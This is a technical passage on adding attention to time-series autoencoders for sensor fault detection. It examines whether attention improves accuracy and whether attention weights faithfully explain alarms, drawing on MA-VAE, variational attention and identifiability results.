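# Attention in autoencoders for time series: accuracy gains and explanations

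## Autoencoders, attention and the two claims made for adding it

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it from the compressed form. Engineers use autoencoders to monitor machines from sensor data. A nuclear reactor or an engine test bench produces plenty of data from normal running, but seldom enough from faults to teach a network what each fault looks like. An autoencoder needs only the normal data. It learns to rebuild normal readings, and engineers treat any later readings it rebuilds badly as suspect.

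Many designers now add attention to these networks, a component that computes coefficients for how much each element of a sequence counts in a weighted sum. They claim that attention makes the detector more accurate and that the coefficients show an operator which readings drove the result, though either claim could be true without the other.

### From a window of readings to an alarm

An autoencoder for time series receives one window at a time, which is a fixed-length stretch of the series. Each variable in the series, such as the readings from one sensor, is a channel. For example, *MA-VAE* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for powertrain tests at Mercedes-Benz that uses 13 channels, including vehicle speed, motor torque and battery voltage, with two readings a second. Each window covers 256 time steps, or 128 seconds, and so contains 3,328 numbers.

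The first half of the network, the encoder, compresses the window $x$ into a latent code $z$. The second half, the decoder, uses $z$ to rebuild a window $\hat{x}$ of the same size as $x$. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the reconstruction error, the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, on normal data. If $z$ holds fewer numbers than $x$, the network has to use regularities in the data, such as the drop in battery voltage when the motor draws more current, because it cannot simply copy $x$. A fault that breaks a regularity should raise the error.

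The detector then reduces the error to an anomaly score, most simply the squared distance $E(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, and raises an alarm whenever $E(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule for other networks that detect anomalies by rebuilding their input. Setting $\tau$ requires no examples of faults either. Correia and colleagues set $\tau$ to the highest score their network produced on a held-back set of normal recordings.

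Their network is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a type that goes back to Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. The latent code of a VAE is a probability distribution. For each window the encoder outputs a mean and a variance, and during training the decoder works from a random draw. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

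Here $q_\phi(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes, $p_\theta(x|z)$ is the decoder's distribution over windows, and $p(z)$ is a fixed prior, usually a standard normal distribution. The first part is large when the decoder gives the true window a low probability. For a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance $\sigma^2$, it equals the expected squared reconstruction error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). The second part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this window is from the prior, so it penalizes the encoder for putting too much detail into the code. This penalty can matter more than the size of the code. In MA-VAE, the code has 16 numbers per time step by default and the input has 13, so the penalty and the random draw, rather than the code's size, must limit how much detail the code holds.

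The decoder in MA-VAE outputs an expected value and a spread for every reading. This allows a finer anomaly score, the negative log-probability of the actual readings, which gives the same deviation more weight where the predicted spread is smaller.

### The problem attention was built to solve

Attention comes from machine translation. Around 2014, translation networks encoded a sentence as one vector of fixed length and generated the translation from that vector. Quality fell sharply as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept one vector for every source word and gave the decoder a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word it produced. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, their network scored 26.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, while the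 version without attention scored 17.82. An attention network trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, which was still higher than the 50-word version without attention.

In their 2018 conference paper *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Energy Time Series Data using Variational Recurrent Autoencoders*, Pereira and Silveira applied the argument to sensor data, saying that one code has too little capacity for a long series. Their own VAE, for the output of solar panels, is an extreme case because it compresses a day of 96 readings into a code of three numbers.

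The calculation starts from the hidden states $h_j$, the vectors that the encoder produces at each input step $j$. In the additive form of Bahdanau and colleagues, the decoder's previous state $s_{i-1}$ determines the weights for output step $i$:

$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $v$ are learned. The score $e_{ij}$ measures how well input step $j$ matches the next output. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The decoder receives the weighted sum $c_i$, called the context vector.

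Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, used a dot product for the score, which runs much faster on ordinary hardware. Every element now has a key, for matching, and a value, for passing on. A query vector stands for the position that needs information:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products make the softmax's gradients almost vanish, which slows learning, so they divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep the scores moderate. When queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, the operation is called self-attention. Designers often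 run several copies, called heads, in parallel. MA-VAE has eight heads, so it produces eight sets of attention weights for every window.

For example, suppose there are three time steps, with the query $(1,1,1,1)$ and the keys $(1,0,1,0)$, $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(1,-1,0,0)$. Each key has four entries, so the divisor is $\sqrt{4} = 2$.

| Time step | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
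|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 1) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 4) |

Each weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials, 11.11. The context vector is 0.24 × (2, 0) + 0.67 × (1, 1) + 0.09 × (0, 4), or about (1.15, 1.03). Additive attention would compute the scores differently but keep the other steps the same.

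### Where designers put it

de Santana Correia and Colombini (2021), in *Attention, Please! A Survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning*, found that researchers mostly treat attention as a module to plug into an existing network. An autoencoder offers several sockets, and the choice decides what a weight refers to.

Attention on the raw inputs multiplies the readings by weights before any encoding. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data*, took inspiration from a forecasting model of this type. Its first stage weights the input variables at each time step, and its second weights the hidden states over time.

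Attention between the encoder and decoder follows the translation model most closely. Pereira and Silveira apply self-attention to the encoder's hidden states and send the decoder a context vector at every time step, along with the latent code. Each context vector has three numbers, so for a day of 96 steps the decoder receives 288 numbers in addition to the three in the latent code. This much extra input creates a risk of the bypass phenomenon, in which information reaches the decoder through attention and the latent code goes unused.

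The third position is on the latent code. In MA-VAE, the raw window supplies the queries and keys, and the latent code supplies the values. The codes of different time steps are therefore mixed using weights computed from the raw readings, and the decoder receives only the mixture. Its successor, *TeVAE* (2024), keeps attention in the same place. Vasili and colleagues also chose the latent code for their reactor sensors, after attention in the encoder or decoder had given poorer results. They suspect that noisy inputs and poorly reconstructed outputs distort the weights in those positions. A weight on the latent code applies to a piece of the code, which may combine readings from many sensors and time steps.

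Some networks consist largely of self-attention layers. *POST* (2026) describes how, without extra constraints, attention in these networks can degenerate until the network reconstructs each time step from itself. The network then copies faults along with the rest of its input, so the reconstruction error used to detect them stays small.

Attention weights can run over time steps or over channels, wherever the attention is placed in the autoencoder. Weights over time steps indicate when something mattered. Pereira and Silveira obtain a square map for each day, with output steps along one side and input steps along the other. Their data have a single channel, so the map cannot identify a sensor. Weights over channels indicate which variable mattered, but not when. Vasili and colleagues compute both for six reactor signals in 20-second windows: one set of six channel weights, and a 20-by-6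 table with one weight for each signal at each second.

### Two claims that need different evidence

Pereira and Silveira make both claims. They added attention to improve the encoding and decoding, and they offer the attention maps as a simple way to visualise a sequence. The two claims have appeared together since attention was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their attention weights to show which source words mattered for each translated word, and Vaswani and colleagues mention more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of self-attention.

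The accuracy claim is that attention helps the network catch more faults, raise fewer false alarms, or both. The direct test is an ablation, which removes one component and measures what changes. The versions with and without attention need the same data, training and method of setting the threshold. Each also needs several runs from different random starting points, because chance can shift the result. The test also requires recordings with labelled faults. A lower reconstruction error on normal data is weaker evidence, since a more capable network may reconstruct the faults better too. Pereira and Silveira had no labelled faults, so they could not compute the usual detection measures. They showed scores and maps for a handful of example days and did not compare their network with a version without attention.

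The explanation claim is that the attention weights show how the network reaches its output. Vasili and colleagues put it strongly for their reactor model, describing the weights as "highlighting the features and the duration that exhibit deviations from normal patterns". Detection scores cannot settle whether that interpretation is right, because a network may detect faults very well while its weights reveal little about how. Researchers can test it by altering the weights, or removing the readings with the largest weights, and recording whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

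### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depended on, and plausible if it convinces people, whether or not the model worked that way.

They illustrate the gap with an imaginary text model that comes with a heat map of important words. The map marks random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions. The map is plausible and helpful, but the marked words had no part in producing the answer.

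For that reason Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement and human labels as tests of faithfulness. This is awkward for sensor data, where the natural check on an explanation is whether it points to the root-cause channel, the one labelled as the origin of the fault. That label doesn't show what the network computed, so an explanation that agrees with it is plausible but may not be faithful. It can still help a technician by pointing to the right pump. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as a third quality alongside plausibility and faithfulness, but warns that unfaithful explanations can hide the ways a model fails.

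Jacovi and Goldberg also address designs that supposedly explain themselves, such as attention. They hold that built-in interpretability needs the same tests as an explanation added afterwards. They do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and must lose something. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

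### What "the prediction" of an autoencoder is

A faithful explanation describes what the output depended on, but an autoencoder used as a detector has more than one output. "The prediction" can mean the rebuilt signal, the anomaly score or the alarm. In MA-VAE, the decoder first produces the rebuilt signal, which consists of an expected value and a spread for each channel and time step. Comparing this signal with the actual readings gives the anomaly score. The detector then takes the highest score in the whole recording and raises the alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

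One of the faults that Correia and colleagues staged shows why the difference matters. They entered a wrong wheel diameter at the test bench, which made the recorded vehicle speed wrong but left the other channels behaving normally. Suppose the network rebuilds the speed mainly from torque and current. A faithful explanation of the rebuilt speed would then refer to torque and current. But the score is high because the recorded speed disagrees with the rebuilt one, so an explanation of the score has to include the speed channel. The alarm also depends on the threshold, and an engineer who raises it can silence the alarm without changing any attention weights.

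Attention acts inside the network, before the comparison that produces the score. Its weights can therefore at best directly explain the rebuilt signal, and using them to explain the score needs a separate argument. Reading the score channel by channel can also mislead. Vasili and colleagues point out that an autoencoder learns correlations across its inputs, so a large error in one sensor can spread to the others. *Low Rank Transformer for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2026) traces that spread in a simulation with two series of 500 steps. A disturbance in the first series between steps 200 and 300 passes through the latent code of a small self-attention model and alters the rebuilt signal. The simulation uses one set of weights for the disturbance's effect on the latent code and a separate set for its effect on each rebuilt series.

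## What attention weights can tell us in theory

Attention acts before the autoencoder compares the input with its reconstruction to compute the anomaly score, so the attention weights don't account for everything that raises an alarm. The derivative of the score shows what they leave out. The weights are harder to interpret than a heat map suggests, even when they are used only to explain the reconstruction.

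### The part of the score that skips the network

Written out reading by reading, the squared-error score is $s = \sum_k (x_k - \hat{x}_k)^2$. Each rebuilt reading $\hat{x}_k$ may depend on every input, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} = 2\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i) \;-\; 2\sum_k (x_k - \hat{x}_k)\,\frac{\partial \hat{x}_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The first term comes from comparing the reading directly with its rebuilt value, and equals twice the residual, the gap between the two. The second term comes from the reading's effect through the network. It multiplies each reading's residual by how far that reading's rebuilt value moves when $x_i$ moves, then adds up the products. Attention influences the size of every residual because it helps produce $\hat{x}$. But the direct route from $x_i$ to the score contains no attention weight, so even weights that perfectly explained every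 rebuilt value would leave out the first term.

For example, suppose a detector monitors torque and speed, in units where speed is normally half the torque. Its network puts all its attention on torque, rebuilds torque exactly and rebuilds speed as half the torque. A faulty speed sensor then records 5 when the torque is 4. The rebuilt speed is 2, and the score is $(5-2)^2 = 9$. The gradient of the score is 6 for speed and −3 for torque, so the score is twice as sensitive to the speed reading, even though speed has an attention weight of zero. An engineer who used the weights to explain the alarm would inspect the torque sensor.

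*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) sets the same requirement without the derivative, stating that an explanation "must be connected to the error".

The size of the network term depends on how the autoencoder handles unusual inputs. *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection* (2020), which deals with images, describes an autoencoder as projecting each input onto the surface formed by everything it can rebuild. If the projection always lands on the nearest point of that surface, the residual is at right angles to the surface, while any small change in the input moves the rebuilt window along it. The network term is therefore zero, and the gradient is twice the residual.

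Even in this ideal case, the residuals don't single out the faulty sensor. In the torque example, a nearest-point projection would reconstruct speed as 2.6 and torque as 5.2, leaving a residual of 2.4 for speed and −1.2 for torque, even though the torque sensor is healthy. Real autoencoders need not behave this way, since training penalizes errors on normal windows and doesn't control how the network reconstructs faulty ones.

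Scores based on probability also have a direct term. With a Gaussian decoder, it is the residual divided by the predicted variance. Pereira and Silveira use a Laplace distribution, so the direct term is $\pm 1/b_i$ regardless of the residual's size, where $b_i$ is the predicted spread.

A defender of attention can accept all this and still make a weaker claim, that the weights may help explain why the network expected a speed of 2. The residual shows that the recorded speed was different, and an engineer could use both pieces of information.

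Some detectors also build attention into the score, which weakens the objection. *Surprised by Attention* (2026) mentions several that score the weights themselves, and introduces one that scores both the reconstruction error and how poorly a predictor forecasts the query vectors. *Low Rank Transformer for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection and Localization* uses the rank of the attention matrix (the number of linearly independent rows), which rose in anomalous windows, so the weights contribute directly to the score. Those weights run over time steps, however, so the detector needs a separate calculation to identify a channel. SARAD, another system that the paper describes, computes attention between channels and scores changes in those weights, but it too ranks channels by reconstruction error to locate the fault.

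### Attention weighs mixtures of readings

An engineer might only want to know how the network arrived at the rebuilt signal. For that purpose the weights would have to refer to readings, but in many designs they refer to hidden states. A simple recurrent network computes its state at time $t$ as

$$h_t = \tanh(U x_t + W h_{t-1})$$

The product $U x_t$ combines all the channels at time $t$, and $W h_{t-1}$ brings in the previous state, which already contains information from earlier readings. Pereira and Silveira's encoder also runs backwards through the window, so each state can hold information from the whole day. A weight of 0.6 on the noon state therefore does not mean that 60 percent of the context vector comes from the noon reading.

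The derivative of the context vector $c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$ shows what the weight leaves out:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_q} = \sum_t \alpha_t \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_q} + \sum_t h_t \frac{\partial \alpha_t}{\partial x_q}$$

The reading at time $q$ affects the output through every state that depends on it and through the attention weights. The weight $\alpha_q$ multiplies only one term of the first sum.

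Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, raised this problem for forecasting models. They argue that attention over states of this kind gives a biased measure of a variable's importance, because each state encodes information from all the variables. Their remedy is to give every variable its own hidden state. In the stricter of their two versions, IMV-Tensor, each variable has what amounts to a separate recurrent network. Attention over time first summarises each variable's history. The network then makes one forecast $\mu_n$ from each variable $n$ and combines them:

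$$\hat{y} = \sum_n \mu_n \, \Pr(z = n)$$

The probabilities $\Pr(z=n)$ are the variable weights. Each now multiplies a forecast made from a single variable, so its meaning is much clearer. The looser version, IMV-Full, also keeps separate states, but the gates that control their updates receive all the variables, so some mixing remains.

To test the resulting importance values, Guo and colleagues kept only the top half of the variables, retrained the network on them and checked whether its error grew. They did the same with two older attention models, DUAL and RETAIN, and with variables chosen by their correlation with the target. The table gives root-mean-square errors with all the variables, then with half, averaged over five training runs.

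| Network and ranking method | Air pollution in Beijing | Output of a solar plant | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMV-Tensor, its own importance values | 24.29 → 24.12 | 156.32 → 157.64 | 0.009 → 0.007 |
| IMV-Tensor, correlation with the target | 24.29 → 24.84 | 156.32 → 161.98 | 0.009 → 0.013 |
| DUAL, attention weights | 25.31 → 25.09 | 163.29 → 171.30 | 0.019 → 0.026 |
| RETAIN, coefficients based on attention | 31.12 → 49.25 | 250.69 → 226.38 | 0.048 → 0.060 |

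IMV-Tensor lost almost no accuracy, while the older models usually got worse. The advantage over plain correlation is small for air pollution and larger for room temperature. The test shows which variables are useful to a newly trained network, but the original network may have relied on others. The importance values are averages over the training data, so they cannot explain an individual alarm. Guo and colleagues found it hard to judge importance from the attention values of individual examples.

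The remedy might also make an autoencoder worse at detecting faults, because variables in IMV-Tensor interact only in the final weighting. A wrong wheel diameter, like the one staged in the MA-VAE tests, shows up only as an abnormal relation between channels, so a detector needs to model such relations well.

Self-attention networks mix their inputs in another way. According to *Low Rank Transformer for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection and Localization*, they typically begin with a convolution, which turns the channels into new features $\tilde{y}^{(k)}$. Each feature is a weighted sum of many channels over a few neighbouring time steps. For a network without skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past the layer), the paper derives the form

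$$z_t^{(j)} = \sum_k b_{kj} \sum_q a_{tq}\, \tilde{y}_q^{(k)}$$

The coefficients $a_{tq}$ come from attention, while $b_{kj}$ come from learned matrices that stay the same for every window. The same $a_{tq}$ applies to every feature, so attention here weights time steps but not channels. A standard network does have skip connections, so its output is a sum over all the routes through or around the attention layers. Three layers give eight routes, one of which contains no attention. The attention map from any single layer therefore covers only part of the calculation. To reduce the mixing of channels, the paper's detector lets each feature draw on just two channels, chosen from strongly correlated pairs.

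Mixing may do less harm than this suggests. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to measure how much each input word contributed to the hidden vectors of BERT, a language model built from self-attention. A word's contribution to the vector at its own position shrank from layer to layer, but the word usually remained the largest single contributor. Most of the rest came from nearby words. If the same holds for sensor data, a weight on a time step points to roughly the right moment. It still doesn't show which sensor mattered, because the channels at that moment remain blended.

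### Different weights can give the same output

Suppose that each hidden state did stand for exactly one time step, and that the states for three steps were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) give the context vector (0.5, 0.5), and so do the weights (0, 0, 1). If the context vector is all that the decoder receives, then the rebuilt window, the score and the alarm are the same in both cases. Yet one heat map would highlight the first two steps and the other only the third. (A softmax never outputs an exact zero, but it can come arbitrarily close.)

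*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that a faithful explanation should support the counterfactual that if the weights had been different, the output would have been different too. In the example, the weights could have been different without changing the output, so they don't meet this condition.

The problem grows with the length of the window. Let there be $T$ states $h_1, \dots, h_T$ with $d$ entries each, and let $\alpha$ be the actual weights. Different weights $\alpha + \delta$ give the same context vector and still sum to one if

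$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} \delta_j h_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{T} \delta_j = 0$$

These are $d+1$ linear equations in $T$ unknowns, so the weights can change in at least $T-d-1$ independent directions without any effect. Brunner and colleagues prove that this freedom remains even though the new weights must not be negative. A softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive.

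A window of 256 steps with a code of 64 numbers per step has at least 191 free directions. For the same window, MA-VAE's default of 16 numbers per step would leave at least 239 for each set of weights. With 64 numbers per step, the formula guarantees none for a 20-step window, the length that Vasili and colleagues use. But the formula gives only a minimum. It also guarantees none in the three-state example, where alternatives exist because the third state lies halfway between the other two. The free directions also differ in how far the weights can move along them. If one state already has almost all the weight, most moves soon push another weight below zero.

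Compression after the attention step can create more ways to change the weights without affecting the result. Pereira and Silveira's states have 256 entries for a day of 96 steps, so the formula doesn't guarantee that any such changes exist. But two layers then reduce each context vector to three means and at most three spreads. Keeping these numbers and the sum of the weights fixed takes at most seven equations. The 96 weights for a time step could therefore change in at least 89 independent directions without altering the distribution from which the decoder's input is drawn.

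Brunner and colleagues propose a partial fix called effective attention, which subtracts the component of the weights that has no influence on the output. In the three-state example, this changes both sets of weights to one third for every state. In BERT, effective and raw attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, the length of its value vectors, and their correlation fell as texts grew longer. The raw weights of the middle layers peaked at the marker that separates sentences. This peak disappeared from the effective weights, so it had not affected the output of those layers.

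Effective attention can contain negative numbers and need not sum to one, so it is hard to read as shares. Naim and Asher change the projection so that the result always sums to one. It can still be negative, although they argue that it cannot. For three states with single entries 0, 1 and 2, and weights 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, their projection gives about −0.15, 0.33 and 0.82. Their method nevertheless selects one representative from each family of equivalent weights. In text experiments, ordinary weights and the alternative weights constructed with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method had the same projection, up to rounding.

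Another reply is that an attention head cannot produce many of the alternative weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that a head has to compute its weights from queries and keys. If these vectors have length $d_k$, the score matrix $QK^\top$ has rank at most $d_k$, so the head cannot produce weights that need scores of a higher rank. They trained a film review classifier with keys of length 64, and constructed 1,000 alternative weight matrices for each of a sample of reviews between 66 and 128 tokens long. Every alternative required scores of full rank, above the limit of 64.

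This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Bhardwaj and colleagues built the alternatives from random combinations, which nearly always have full rank, so rarer low-rank alternatives may exist. They also conclude that the weights can still be non-unique. The rank limit only restricts a matrix with a row of weights for each output step. It can't rule out alternative weights in a design that computes a single row per window, because one row has a rank of at most one.

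They also suggest two ways to make the weights more nearly unique. The first is to shorten the keys, which tightens the rank limit. Accuracy on the film reviews was higher with keys of length 1 (88.4%) than with keys of length 64 (80.3%). The second is to lengthen the value vectors. Vectors of 512 numbers left no free directions for texts of up to about 380 tokens. Both changes worked for classifying text, but longer value vectors have a drawback in a detector that rebuilds its input, because they also make it easier for a fault to pass through to the output.

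The weights in Pereira and Silveira's network are even less free to vary. The network has no learned query or key matrices and scores two time steps by the scaled dot product of their hidden states, so the states completely determine the weights. When all states have the same length, no dot product $h_i^\top h_j$ can exceed $h_i^\top h_i$, so each time step's largest weight is on itself whatever the data contain. If the states also change smoothly, the next largest weights are on its neighbours. Pereira and Silveira found that the weights clustered around the diagonal of their attention maps and took this as support for the idea that most of the relevant context lies close by, but their scoring rule favours that pattern wherever the relevant context lies.

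The three-state example also shows that the actual weights are not arbitrary. Changing the third state to (1, 1) while keeping the weights fixed leaves the context vector at (0.5, 0.5) with the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), but moves it to (1, 1) with (0, 0, 1). The weights determine how the context vector responds to changes in the window, so they contain information about how the calculation works. Non-uniqueness does rule out the stronger claim that the network had to attend to those steps to produce this output.

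Weights can also lose their meaning when the hidden states are merely similar. Every context vector is an average of the states, so two context vectors can never lie further apart than the two most distant states. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this similarity in text models based on the LSTM, a common recurrent network. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states:

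$$\mathrm{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos\!\big(h_t, \bar{h}\big)$$

The LSTM states had cosine scores between 0.43 and 0.77 across 12 datasets, while vectors in random directions had scores between 0.02 and 0.30. A cosine of 0.77 is an angle of about 40 degrees, so the states were far from identical. A more telling result is that randomly shuffling the attention weights, a test introduced by Jain and Wallace, hardly changed the output on several datasets.

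Mohankumar and colleagues then changed the training to make the states point in more varied directions. Their Orthogonal LSTM removes from each new state the part that points in the same direction as the mean of the earlier states. Their Diversity LSTM adds a penalty for conicity to the training loss, which reduced conicity by 71 to 93 percent. Shuffling the weights now changed the output substantially, and deleting the states with the largest weights reversed the model's decision sooner. The correlation between attention and gradients rose by 65 percent on average, although it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on one dataset.

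Most accuracies stayed close to the original, with some exceptions. On questions about CNN news articles, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 58.2% with the Diversity LSTM and to 54.3% with the Orthogonal LSTM.

These results make a good case that attention can be trained to be more faithful, at least in text classifiers. In sensor data, however, similar hidden states can represent the data accurately, because a machine that runs steadily produces almost the same readings for minutes at a time. The method's penalty on similarity would push the encoder to add differences that the readings do not contain.

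### How attention can leave the latent code unused

In a VAE, attention also affects what the rest of the network learns. Suppose attention gives the decoder a context vector $c$ computed directly from the encoder's states, with no random draw and no penalty. The two-part loss then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z,c)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

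If $c$ contains enough information to rebuild the window, the decoder can ignore $z$ without making the first part of the loss any worse. The encoder can then lower the loss by outputting the prior for every window, $q_\phi(z|x) = p(z)$, which reduces the second part to zero. In this outcome, called the bypass phenomenon, the code is pure noise, because the average divergence is an upper limit on how much information the code holds about the input.

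Bahuleyan, Mou and colleagues described the phenomenon in text generation in *Variational Attention for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017). Their clearest demonstration uses a simpler shortcut than attention, a link that copies the encoder's final state into the decoder. They trained a VAE on about 80,000 sentences with and without this link, then generated ten sentences from random draws of the code for each of 1,000 new inputs. Given "the men are playing musical instruments", the network without the link produced variations about musicians, women and video games, while the network with it mostly repeated the input. The link lowered the average entropy of the word frequencies, a measure of variety, from 2.52 to 2.01. In a similar experiment in *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018), Bahuleyan found that the divergence term gradually vanished during training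 when the link was present.

The evidence for attention itself is less direct. Bahuleyan and colleagues' solution, variational attention, treats the context vector like the latent code. The network computes the usual weighted sum, uses it as the mean of a normal distribution, and passes on a random draw from that distribution. A second divergence term penalizes differences between this distribution and a prior. Compared with ordinary attention in a network that generates questions about a passage, variational attention raised entropy from 2.21 to 2.32 and the share of distinct word pairs from 17.6% to about 23%. Overlap with human questions, measured by BLEU-4, fell only slightly, from 5.08 to 4.87 or 4.96 depending on the prior. In a dialogue task, entropy rose less, from 2.11 to 2.17.

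The greater variety could mean that the network is using the latent code $z$ again, but it could also come from noise in the context vectors alone, since they are now random too. The comparison also includes no variational network without attention, so it doesn't show how much variety ordinary attention removes.

Pereira and Silveira adopted variational attention for solar-energy data, citing the bypass phenomenon as their reason. Their encoder reads the day's output, with some noise added during training, and its final state determines the mean and spread of the latent code $z$. The weighted sum for each step $t$ does not go to the decoder as it is, but determines the mean and spread of the context vector $c_t$. The decoder receives random draws of both, with the same $z$ at every step. The loss for one sequence is

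$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z,c)\big] + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde{q}_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde{q}^{\,a}_\phi(c_t|x)\,\|\,p(c_t)\big)\Big]$$

The expectation is over random draws of $z$ and all the context vectors. Both priors are standard normal. The factor $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$ starts near zero and grows during training, so the network learns to reconstruct before the penalties take full effect. The factor $\eta$ sets how strongly attention is penalized relative to the latent code.

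Pereira and Silveira set $\eta$ to 0.01, which leaves much of the incentive to bypass $z$ in place. One unit of divergence in a single context vector receives a hundredth of the penalty it would receive in $z$. Information that all 96 time steps need incurs about the same penalty through the context vectors as through $z$, because 96 × 0.01 is 0.96. But a detail that matters to only one step, such as a sudden spike, incurs a hundredth of the penalty if it passes through that step's context vector instead of $z$. Spikes are among the anomalies the detector is supposed to reconstruct badly. Bahuleyan and colleagues used a factor of 0.1 in their own experiments because 0.01 had improved variety only slightly.

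Pereira and Silveira did not compare their design with ordinary attention. They report the total loss, −3.15 in training and −3.12 in validation, without the separate divergence terms needed to detect a bypass. Their plots suggest that the latent code stayed in use. The codes of successive 32-step windows traced a loop that repeated every day, and the labelled faults departed from it. A code that had collapsed to the prior would show no such pattern. However, the plots do not show how much information the code held, because the methods used to draw them, principal component analysis and t-SNE, can make even small variations visible.

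A bypass would make detection worse if it let faults reach the decoder through the context vectors. It would improve the explanation in one respect, because the attention weights would then lie on the only route from the readings to the rebuilt signal. Variational attention should help detection by restricting what can get through, but it should weaken the explanation, because the decoder receives a random draw that the weights only partly determine.

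## Experiments that remove attention and measure accuracy

Theory doesn't establish whether attention makes an autoencoder better at detecting faults. An ablation compares a network with attention to the same network without it. This measures the effect of attention in that particular network, after the other parts have adapted to its absence. If attention improved accuracy, the ablation doesn't show why. The detector may have learned to pick out the relevant moments, but it may also have benefited from averaging over time, from extra parameters or from a change in how much information reaches the decoder.

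### How an ablation can mislead

Removing attention usually removes trainable parameters too, so the reduced network may be less accurate just because it is smaller. To control for this, experimenters can replace attention with a component of similar size, or keep the attention component but give every element the same weight. The second method also tests whether weighting elements differently improves accuracy.

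Accuracy can also differ by chance. Coulaud, Akbarinia and Masseglia (2026), in *Disjoint or Overlapping?*, trained several detectors from five random starting points (seeds). For TimesNet, a convolutional network, the score on a single series could differ by up to 30 percent between two seeds.

The measured benefit of attention also depends on the accuracy measure. Precision is the share of alarms that are real faults, recall is the share of faults that raise an alarm, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. All three depend on the alarm threshold, so attention can look useful when the version with it happened to get a better threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids this by averaging precision over all levels of recall. But an operator still has to pick one threshold, usually without having seen any faults.

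Designers also tend to tune the full network and then delete a part of it, so the reduced version has settings chosen for the full one. Coulaud and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder without attention under 54 combinations of settings, and its area under the precision-recall curve on 350 series ranged from 0.34 to 0.47. With the best settings, overlapping the test windows instead of placing them end to end raised the area from 0.37 to 0.47. TimesNet scored 0.18 in a public ranking and 0.40 after Coulaud and colleagues tuned it and used overlapping windows. Few of the gains that designers report for attention are this large.

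### Removing attention from the Mercedes-Benz detector

Correia and colleagues ran the most detailed ablations of this kind on their powertrain data. MA-VAE's encoder has two recurrent layers that process the window forwards and backwards. The model samples from the latent distribution during training and uses the distribution's means during detection.

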